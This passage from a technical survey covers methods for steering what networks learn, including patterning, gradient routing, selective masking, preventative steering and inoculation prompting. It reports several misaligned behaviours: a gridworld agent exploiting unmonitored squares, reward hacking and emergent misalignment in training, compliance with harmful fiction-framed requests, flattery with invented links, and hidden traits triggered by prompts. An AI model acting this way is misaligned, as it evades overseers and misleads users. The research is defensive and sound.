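and rescaled so that the probabilities still add up to 1. To first order, the new average is

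⟨φ⟩ − nβh · (⟨φΔ⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨Δ⟩).

The bracket is the covariance of φ and Δ, so the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, Δ).

Suppose there are only two equally likely settings, with φ = 0 and φ = 2, and the loss on x is 1 below average at the first and 1 above average at the second. Its covariance with φ is then 1. If nβh = 0.1, then by the formula ⟨φ⟩ should fall from 1 to 0.9. Recomputing the probabilities gives 0.55 and 0.45, so the new average is 0.90.

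One batch of samples around an existing network is therefore enough to estimate how it would respond to more of any example. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated grid of small magnets, divided by a wall with one gap. At some temperatures, a magnet's direction covaried over 25 times as strongly with the total for its own half as with the total for the other half, so an observer could infer which half the magnet was in without seeing the grid. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach to look for structure in a small language model.

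### From a target to new example weights

Patterning runs this calculation in reverse. Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each observable and a column for each example or type of example. If dh lists small changes in the weight of each type, the observables change by

dμ = χ · dh,

ignoring the factor nβ. The developer chooses dμ and solves for dh.

Consider two types of string that both bracket rules reject. An "almost nested" string, such as `()))`, is a nested string followed by two extra closing brackets. An "almost equal" string, such as `))()`, has counts that differ by two and a height that is mostly below zero. Suppose that giving each type an extra 1% of the dataset's weight changes the two coefficients as follows, in some small unit:

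| | Almost nested | Almost equal |
|---|---|---|
| Nested's coefficient | +3 | +1 |
| Equal-Count's coefficient | +1 | +2 |

To favour Nested, the developer might want its coefficient to fall by 1 and Equal-Count's to rise by 1. Inverting the matrix gives

dh = (1/5) · [2·(−1) − 1·1, −1·(−1) + 3·1] = (−0.6, 0.8).

The developer should take 0.6% of the weight away from almost-nested strings, add 0.8% to almost-equal ones, and shrink the rest of the dataset slightly to keep the total the same. As a check, 3·(−0.6) + 1·0.8 = −1 and 1·(−0.6) + 2·0.8 = 1.

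A real dataset has many more examples than the developer has observables, so many reweightings would reach the same target. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, χ†, picks the smallest:

dh = χ† · dμ.

If no reweighting can reach the target, the method gives the one that comes closest. It becomes unreliable when two observables respond to the data in almost the same way. If the table's second row were +3 and +1.1, the same target would require changes of −7 and +20, which are far too large for a calculation that assumes small changes. If the rows were identical, no reweighting could move the coefficients in opposite directions.

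For the bracket task, Wang and Murfet used a shortcut. They subtracted Nested's row from Equal-Count's and favoured the strings with the largest difference. This matches the full solution if the rows are uncorrelated and equally long. The rows in the table are correlated and differ in length. For them, the shortcut gives (−2, 1), which would lower Nested's coefficient by 5 but leave Equal-Count's unchanged.

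### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit, which lets a language model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", the circuit makes "cat" more likely as the next word. One attention head attends to the token before each position, and a head in the next layer uses that information to find what followed the earlier "the".

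The model had 3 million parameters, two layers and 16 attention heads, and no feed-forward layers. Each head was an observable, and each token in the training text was an example. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix of heads and tokens into pairs, each linking a pattern across the heads to a pattern across the tokens. Earlier work had found that the second-strongest pair linked the induction circuit to repeated phrases. The formula strengthens or weakens a pattern across the heads by changing the weight of the tokens in the matching pattern.

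Wang and Murfet therefore multiplied the loss on tokens with strong induction scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new models with each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With multipliers of 2 and 4, the circuit formed earlier and was stronger. The ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, whereas those with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

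Anyone who knew about the circuit could have guessed that removing repeated phrases would suppress it, so the susceptibilities were useful mainly for finding the relevant tokens without a hand-written definition of a repeated phrase. All three altered settings gave a higher loss on the original text than ordinary training. Suppressing the circuit also changed how the heads responded to numbers and word endings. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

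### Moving networks between the bracket rules

The bracket experiment was more ambitious because it tried to change which of two solutions a network reached. Wang and Murfet took 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained and measured their susceptibilities to 1,024 training strings. They then compared the average susceptibilities of the three networks that best followed Nested with those of the three that best followed Equal-Count. The strings with the largest differences included the almost-nested and almost-equal types.

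They generated thousands more of each type and made two new datasets. For one, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 false strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested strings. For the other, they removed 67,100 false strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal ones. The labels were the same under both rules, as before. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on strings with equal counts in the wrong order, where Nested scores 1 and Equal-Count scores 0:

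| Training data | Mean accuracy by the Nested rule |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

With extra almost-nested strings in the training data, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, which closely matches the theory. When Wang and Murfet measured the coefficients of 15 existing networks on the new data, the estimates were substantially higher than before for Nested networks and barely changed for Equal-Count ones.

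Wang and Murfet chose the almost-equal strings to raise Equal-Count's coefficient, but the estimated coefficients fell for all the networks, and fell much further for those that followed Nested. The gap between the rules still moved in Nested's favour, and more networks learned Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a calculation that assumes small changes. The shortcut could also have contributed, since in the two-by-two example it lowers Nested's coefficient without raising Equal-Count's, even when the changes are small.

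The paper attributes the weaker effect of almost-equal strings to how common they already were. About 3,700 of every 100,000 random strings were almost-equal, compared with about 500 that were almost-nested, so adding more almost-equal strings made less difference.

The experiment is good evidence that the mix of familiar strings can affect a network's behaviour on unfamiliar ones, but it has two limitations as a way to specify an algorithm. To measure the susceptibilities, Wang and Murfet needed networks that already followed each rule, and they identified those networks by testing them on strings like `)(`. Someone who can run that test can also add those strings to the training set. The two rules also compute different functions, so the experiment doesn't show that training data can select between two procedures for computing the same function.

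### Removing a style bias from a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. RM-Bench tests reward models for bias towards long, heavily formatted answers by pairing right and wrong answers written in varying styles. The right answer is longer or more heavily formatted on the easy split, the wrong answer is on the hard split, and the two match in style on the normal split.

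The observables were the model's average losses on the three splits. Wang and colleagues set a target of (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on the easy split, a slightly lower one on the normal split and a lower one on the hard split. They computed a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs and trained the model again from the original language model, Gemma 2 9B. About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They also used the same weights to train three other reward models, without measuring any new susceptibilities:

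| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy compared with ordinary training. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark, though Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing the target.

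After patterning, the 9B model's accuracy on the hard split rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but its accuracy on the easy split fell by almost the same amount. It became less biased without becoming a better judge overall. The effect is clearest on chat questions, where accuracy was 90.5% on the easy split and 29.9% on the hard split before patterning, and 65.5% and 65.9% afterwards. The bias hardly changed on questions about code.

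The weights transferred well to other Gemma 2 models but only weakly to Llama. Transfer matters in practice because estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, before any retraining. SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features while the reward model runs, needs no training and has improved another model by up to 13.2 points on the hard split.

One advantage of patterning is that people can inspect the weights it assigns to training data. The patterned 9B model's accuracy fell by 44.1 points on the easy version of prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The calculation had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27. Setting their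 weights back to 1 reduced the drop to 13.3 points and kept the improvement on the hard split.

They then specified a target for each split in each of five subject areas. This preserved accuracy on the harmless prompts and raised the overall score by 1.7 points and the hard split score by 10.2, but the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points.

### Whether a benchmark loss is an internal specification

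The targets in this experiment are losses on a benchmark, which depend only on the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging the losses over nearby settings of the model's weights makes them sensitive to how the model computes its reward. But the targets don't determine which variables the model uses, so a model that estimates length and subtracts a correction at the end could meet them just as well as one that never estimates length. The successful transfer also suggests that the example weights reflect properties of the data more than the internals of one network.

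The reward-model experiment is therefore better described as setting a behavioural target and using internal measurements to reach it. The induction experiment comes closer to an internal specification, because each observable belonged to a particular attention head and the target was a pattern across those heads. But measuring how sensitive the loss is to a head's weights does not show what the head computes. Wang and Murfet could call the pattern an induction circuit only because other researchers had already worked out how such circuits behave.

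A behavioural target also has the problems of behavioural tests. Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting a reward model for length can make the language model trained on it overconfident. Wang and colleagues have not yet trained a language model on their patterned reward model, so they don't know whether doing so would have a similar side effect.

The developer must still choose the target, because the mathematics does not determine it. Murfet and other researchers from Timaeus, where they developed patterning, have since formed a nonprofit, Resolution, with staff from the UK AI Security Institute. Its founders write that singular learning theory might supply "the knobs" but not the settings. Developers could use it to learn when and how to influence a model, but not to decide how the model should behave.

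### Gradient descent and the posterior

Developers train networks with gradient descent or a variant of it, not by drawing weights from the posterior. The measurements don't require the two to agree, because researchers can sample around any trained network. But to predict that more training runs will reach Nested when it becomes more probable under the posterior, researchers have to assume that gradient descent favors roughly the same solutions.

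Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis. They cite Mingard and colleagues' finding that gradient descent often reaches the same functions as random sampling, and regard their own retraining results as further support. But the posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser, so it can't explain the differences between SGD and Muon. Changing the example weights also changes the gradient at every step, so the bracket results could have come partly from the path of training. Repeating the experiment with several optimisers would help separate these explanations.

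The estimated susceptibilities may also be inaccurate because of sampling. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, proved that the estimates approach the true values as the dataset grows, but the proof doesn't bound the error for a dataset of a given size. It also assumes accurate averages over the posterior, which the noisy sampler may not provide. Small errors in χ can become large errors in its pseudo-inverse, for the same reason that nearly identical rows led to changes of −7 and +20.

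*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested the underlying idea on Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained solution. When the pull toward that solution was made strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimates reflected only the pull.

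Ji and colleagues therefore measured the steepness of the loss around each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers more directly, at 154 points in training. They had already used interventions to identify a circuit for matching brackets. If the geometry in the theory reflects how the model computes, the loss should become steeper around a component as the model comes to depend on it. Changes in steepness correlated with changes in the effect of removing a component, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. Steepness alone is thus only a rough guide to which parts of a large model are coming to perform a particular task.

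The linear approximation is a separate assumption. In the reward-model experiment, the example weights typically differed from 1 by about 0.56, and the requested changes in loss were about as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues accept that changes this large are well outside the range where the theory guarantees anything. They use the formula only to choose the direction of the change, and they tune its size by trial. They found by experiment that the direction remained useful, but developers would have to check this again for a new target.

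### Forecasting what a preference dataset teaches

A developer can also use a network's internals to examine a dataset without calculating a posterior. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) introduced a method for forecasting what a model will learn from a preference dataset (pairs of preferred and rejected answers), so that the developer can change the data before training.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) run both answers in each pair through the model and use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of features, to record which features are active in each. They group features that tend to occur together, and separately group the pairs by the subject of their answers. For each pair, a feature scores +1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise.

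Suppose four features indicate a refusal. Three are active only in the rejected answer, and the fourth is active in neither answer, so the pair's refusal score is −3/4. If the average score is −0.4 among pairs about crime stories and 0 elsewhere, we would predict that training will make the model refuse such requests less often. We need to compare with other pairs because preferred answers are often longer and so activate more features of every kind.

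To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 pairs, and compared the features in its answers before and after training. The forecasts for groups of features matched the observed changes with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. A second version of the method, which looks for effects tied to particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of these kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the dataset, so their effects are harder to detect. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the figures don't measure how well the method forecasts behaviour on unfamiliar subjects.

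The research institute Ai2 (2026) used the Dolci dataset to train its Olmo 3 models. Training on it improved Olmo's general abilities but made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ai2 publishes every pair of preferred and rejected answers, so Goodfire could trace part of this change to specific examples. In many of them, the prompt presented a dangerous request as fiction, the preferred answer complied, and the rejected one refused.

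The method also revealed changes that nobody had thought to test for. After training, Llama flattered users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, and it answered sensitive questions with more web links, almost all of which were made up. One group of pairs taught the model to write stories in which people pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish.

Bhalla and colleagues found it easier to predict a change than to prevent it. They tried removing examples, changing the prompt used when training on them, and using feature scores to alter the training signal. Altering the reward worked best for the harmful requests, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But when they tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds often declined too. Of the four narrow behaviours they targeted, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount.

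The fish stories illustrate why removing data can fail. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the matching pairs, but the model still became somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data for an earlier stage of Olmo's training. They suspect that the model had already learned the behaviour in that stage, and that related pairs left in the preference data were enough to strengthen it.

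## Controlling what each update may change

Deleting a training example also removes anything useful the model could learn from it. In the Goodfire essay, McGrath gives the example of arithmetic written in pirate-speak. A developer who wants the model to learn the arithmetic but not the pirate-speak could rewrite the texts, or keep them and change what the model learns from them.

### Deleting a direction from the gradient

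McGrath first used a sparse autoencoder to split the gradient from one such text into parts. For each feature in the autoencoder's dictionary, McGrath measured how far the gradient points along the feature's direction, weighted the result by how active the feature is, and averaged over the text. Training on the text would strengthen features for pirate-speak and arithmetic, but also for encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So".

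The obvious next step is to delete the pirate part. If g is the gradient with respect to a layer's activations and v is a direction of length 1 that represents pirate-speak, the developer would replace g with

g − (g·v) · v.

McGrath claims that this eventually fails, and a small example shows how training could get around it. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, the pirate direction is (1, 0), and later layers compute a pirate score of h₁ + 0.5·h₂. The target score for the texts is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. If gradient descent could adjust the activations directly, starting from (0, 0), it would end at (0.8, 0.4). With the first component of the gradient deleted, it would end at (0, 2). The score is 1 in both cases, so the deletion only makes training five times slower. Even if the later layers used only h₁ at first, training could change their weights so that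 they also used h₂.

The essay gives no experiment or citation for the claim. The closest evidence comes from Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also from Goodfire. They trained an image model to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs with every land bird on land and every water bird on water. To stop the model from relying on the background, they penalised it whenever its answer depended on the direction that represented the background. When they kept this direction fixed, the model's representation of the background moved to other directions that the penalty did not cover. When they recomputed the direction every 50 steps, the penalty followed the representation as it moved, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%.

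This supports McGrath's explanation, but penalizing differs from deleting part of the gradient. The fixed penalty also helped somewhat, since accuracy on the worst combination stayed near chance without any penalty. The claim is therefore plausible, but we don't know how quickly deletion fails in a language model.

The deletion conflicts with the training data because it leaves the model's error in place. A developer can avoid the conflict by letting the network learn pirate-speak in a region the developer will later remove, or by supplying the pirate-speak from outside during training so that little error remains for the network to correct.

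### Sending updates to a chosen region

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general way to choose where a network stores what it learns. Training software computes gradients backwards from the loss. Write D(v) for the rate at which the loss changes with an internal value v. If v feeds into several later values u, then D(v) is the sum of D(u) · ∂u/∂v over all of them. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number α, which the developer can set differently for each training example:

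D(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. The network's outputs don't change, only the updates. In code, the developer can apply a mask to each layer's output:

```
for layer, mask in zip(layers, masks):
    act = layer(x)
    x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * stop_gradient(act)
```

`stop_gradient` returns the same number but makes the software treat it as a constant. The two terms therefore always add up to `act`, and gradients flow only where the mask is 1.

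For a worked case, take a model with two blocks of weights, a and b, that computes

(a₁ + b₁) · x₁ + (a₂ + b₂) · x₂.

A plain example has the input (1, 0), a pirate example has the input (0, 1), and the wanted output is 1 for both. All the weights start at zero. After training, the developer deletes block b:

| Training | Block a | Block b | Plain output without b | Pirate output without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
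| Ordinary | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain examples update a, pirate examples update b | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

If the developer has labelled only half of the pirate examples, and the unlabelled ones update both blocks, the weight b₂ grows twice as fast as a₂. Both stop growing once they add up to 1, so a₂ ends at 1/3. If the developer had instead thrown away the labelled pirate examples and trained block a on the rest, a₂ would have reached 1. Block b learns part of what block a would otherwise have learned from the unlabelled examples, because once the output is right, no error remains to change block a. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

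"Gradient Routing" reports signs that restricting the updates for one word can also affect where a model represents related words. In a 303-million-parameter language model, its method blocked the gradient to all but one of the numbers in the residual stream, across 13 layers, wherever the next word was "California". After training, the words most closely tied to that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the method had not been applied to them. Raising the number made the model write about California.

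Cloud and colleagues also tested how cleanly routing can divide a network. They trained an autoencoder to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4. An ordinary autoencoder trained on only one group of digits can reconstruct the other group well, so the separation would not have happened by itself.

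### Removing what the region has learned

If a region holds everything a model knows about a topic, deleting the region should remove that knowledge. Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. They added neurons to the model and steered updates from selected words in the tree and forest stories towards those neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage from the deletion.

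When some forest stories had no label, routing removed more knowledge than data filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 forest stories. When every story was labelled, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain. Routing also made the model worse on other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of routed text.

A competing design sent each story through only one of two modules, and it showed no absorption. This is because, as the worked case shows, block b can absorb what is learned from an unlabelled example only if it helps compute the output for that example.

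Cloud and colleagues then routed 20 words from a sensitive area of biology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on that subject and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion damaged the whole model. The researchers then fine-tuned the model briefly on ordinary text, and afterward on two texts about the subject. The loss on the subject was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, while the loss on ordinary text was only 0.03 higher. The 0.18 increase hardly changed when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in texts on the subject.

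Routing can also separate an agent's behaviours. In one experiment, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid and finished at either a diamond or a ghost. The trainers wanted it to choose diamonds, but only in some episodes could they see where it had finished, and the agent could tell which squares they were monitoring. Ordinary training rewarded every unmonitored finish, so the agent learned to avoid monitored ghosts and head for nearby unmonitored ones. With gradient routing, monitored diamond episodes updated one module, monitored ghost episodes updated another, and unmonitored episodes updated the whole network. With 5% of squares monitored, the agent using only the diamond module did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much monitoring.

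This result addresses a problem that rewards alone could not solve, because no reward function could distinguish the two finishes in unmonitored episodes. But the grid is very simple, and the approach works only if the remaining module acts sensibly by itself. Cloud and colleagues also warn that results depend heavily on which data they route, where they send it and how strong the masks are.

### Selective masking during pretraining

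Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They compute the gradients normally and then set some of the weights' gradients to zero, instead of blocking gradients on their way through the activations. This disturbs the rest of training less. They also train the network to work without the reserved weights:

| Training text | Reserved weights while computing the output | Weights that change |
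|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

To measure how well the method tolerates label errors, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and then tried to remove the Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked into the rest of the network. With data filtering the figure is 100% by definition, because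 the model learns normally from any text the filter misses.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The gradients also gave direct evidence of absorption, since Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights even when the researchers applied no mask. Masking made the model slightly worse at English. When 1% of the Spanish text had no label, the masked model's final loss on English was about the same as a filtered model's after 80% of its training.

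A second experiment used real label errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Their labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which gives each article one main topic and so misses the biology in articles about other subjects, such as medicine. They compared masking with a weak filter that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given loss on general subjects, the masked model had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. It also retained more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. The masked model needed about 5 or 6% more computation to match the general performance of an unfiltered model.

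Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on biology until its loss matched that of a model that had never had anything removed:

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| Unlearning by fine-tuning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Some of the masked model's resistance may come from the model being slightly worse in general. The researchers also retrained a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss as the masked model. The two models behaved alike in the later stages of retraining.

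Both models are tiny by current standards, and the experiments measured loss, not dangerous abilities. Someone could also supply the missing information in a prompt. One advantage over filtering is that a single training run produces two models, one with the knowledge for trusted users and one without it.

Masking lets the developer specify where the network stores a subject, but not how that region computes. The developer can test whether the subject is stored there by deleting the region.

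### Removing a concept while fine-tuning

Routing needs labels for at least some of the data. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs a direction in the activations instead. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works:

1. Fine-tune the model once as usual, and record how its activations change.
2. Look for the main directions of change, either by principal component analysis or with a sparse autoencoder.
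3. Have a person or a language model read the texts that most activate each direction, and pick out the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, deleting those directions from its activations at every step.
5. Stop the deletion once training ends.

The deletion replaces the activations h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of the matrix Q are the deleted directions, chosen to be perpendicular and of length 1. Unlike McGrath's failed example, this changes the outputs during training as well as the gradients, so later layers must do the task without using those directions. But fitting the data may still require the concept, and training can then encode it in some other way.

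Fel and colleagues found a case of this with the bird photographs. They deleted the background from the activations at a model's ninth layer while training all its weights. One of their methods makes the average activations equal for land and water backgrounds, which stops any linear probe from telling the two apart. Suppose land backgrounds give the activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and water backgrounds give (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for land and −1 for water. The real model encoded the background in a similar way. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a newly trained linear probe scored 0.59 at that layer, but a non-linear one scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again.

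Riché and colleagues compared concept ablation with other methods on nine fine-tuning tasks, each of which taught one wanted and one unwanted trait. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than either preventative steering or inoculation prompting. The comparison may understate how well the original method works, because they took the directions from a model trained on the unwanted trait alone and considered only five directions at each layer.

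### Adding the trait instead of removing it

Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). It does the opposite of concept ablation. During fine-tuning, the developer adds the direction for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, to the model's activations, and stops adding it when training ends.

It sounds perverse to push a model towards the trait the developer wants to avoid, but a one-weight example shows why it can work. Suppose the training data call for a trait score of 1. The model's score is w + s, where w is what the weights contribute and s is what the developer adds. With half the squared error as the loss, each step of gradient descent changes w by

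η · (1 − w − s),

so w ends at 1 − s. Without steering, the weights learn the whole trait. With s = 0.6 they learn 0.4 of it, and with s = 1 they learn none. When the developer takes s away, only w remains.

Fel and colleagues credit Bergen and colleagues with showing that steering toward an unwanted concept during training is one of several ways to "explain away" that concept. Other ways change the data, the prompt or the reward. According to *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the idea also works in reverse, so steering against a wanted trait makes the weights learn more of it. In the example, s = −0.5 gives w = 1.5.

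The method relies on the network having something to learn from the data besides the trait. In the bracket task, either Equal-Count or Nested alone explains every training label. If a developer attached a perfect Equal-Count circuit during training, hoping the rest of the network would learn Nested, almost no error would remain, so the network would learn very little of either rule.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, used the method while teaching a model new facts. Fine-tuning a model to state things it doesn't know can also make it more willing to invent things. They wrote 1,000 facts about events after the training cutoff of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and rephrased each one in 20 ways. Both kinds of steering below brought invented answers back to their original level:

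| Method | New facts recalled correctly |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% |
| Adding the hallucination direction during training | 79% |
| Subtracting it when the model answers | 37% |

Preventative steering also preserved the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, whereas subtracting the direction afterwards lowered it. When Chen and Arditi fine-tuned on harmless medical data, preventative steering pushed sycophancy and hallucination below their starting levels. The one-weight example predicts this too, because if fitting the data requires no more of the trait than the model already has, adding s makes the weights learn −s to compensate.

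A more recent audit was less favourable. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, and measured whether steering also changed how often they refused harmful requests. At the strongest steering on the hallucination data, they found:

| Model | Hallucination score | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, with steering |
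|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome, perhaps because the hallucination data had eroded refusals and steering partly prevented that. With sycophancy, the changes were smaller and varied by benchmark. Llama complied with more harmful requests on one and fewer on another. Scores for general knowledge and coherence stayed nearly constant, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the changes in refusals.

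Each result comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues also steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at every layer. This difference may be why the trait remained so strong in the audit.

### Asking for the trait in the prompt

A developer can also supply the trait through the prompt, without editing the activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, and left it out when they used the model. In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

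This works for the same reason as steering. Once the prompt asks for Spanish, Spanish answers are no longer surprising, so little error remains to change the model's general behaviour. The prompt has to convey the right trait, because a similar prompt that didn't mention it had no effect. Tan and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, while a similar prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

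They then tested the method on emergent misalignment. The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. This also helps explain why Betley and colleagues saw no misalignment when the user asked for insecure code for a security class, since that request acted as an inoculation prompt.

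Developers have since used inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning. According to Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others found that the prompts cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% when models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of production training tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models trained with such prompts behaved about as well as models that never learned to cheat. Training a model beforehand on documents that called such cheating acceptable did not give the same protection, even though the model came to express that belief. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has described using inoculation prompts to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also notes that the prompts only partially prevent the cheating itself.

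The method has known failures. The prompt can suppress wanted traits as well as unwanted ones. For example, asking for Spanish made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capitals. In reinforcement learning, asking for bad behaviour can lead the model to try more of it. The prompt also does little if the model refuses the instruction or cannot carry it out.

The most worrying failure is that the trait may remain in the model and reappear when a prompt triggers it. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out misaligned answers in a model they had inoculated. Riché and colleagues got similar results with prompts that negated the original instruction, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". One explanation is that a fixed training prompt makes what the model learns depend partly on that prompt, so removing the prompt hides the behaviour. *Inoculation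 Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the ordinary instruction with a specially learned token, but negating the prompt or using synonyms for the token often still brought out the bad behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes mixing in clean examples to narrow the set of triggers.

### Putting the trait in removable weights

Riché and colleagues tried to avoid such triggers by moving the trait into a separate set of weights. They first trained an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, only on examples of the unwanted trait. With that adapter attached and frozen, they trained a second one on the real task, then removed the first. As in gradient routing, the unwanted trait has its own removable block of weights, but here that block has finished training before the main training starts.

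Supplying an ability through a frozen adapter during training can suppress that ability in the model, even if no prompt could bring it out. In one test, every training answer was in French enciphered by a letter-shifting rule that the model could not follow on request. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from starting to learn the cipher. When a frozen adapter supplied the cipher, the model did not reliably learn it and instead learned to answer in ordinary French, although it saw no unenciphered French during training. In a control across all nine tasks, a frozen adapter with random weights had no such effect, so attaching extra weights was not enough by itself.

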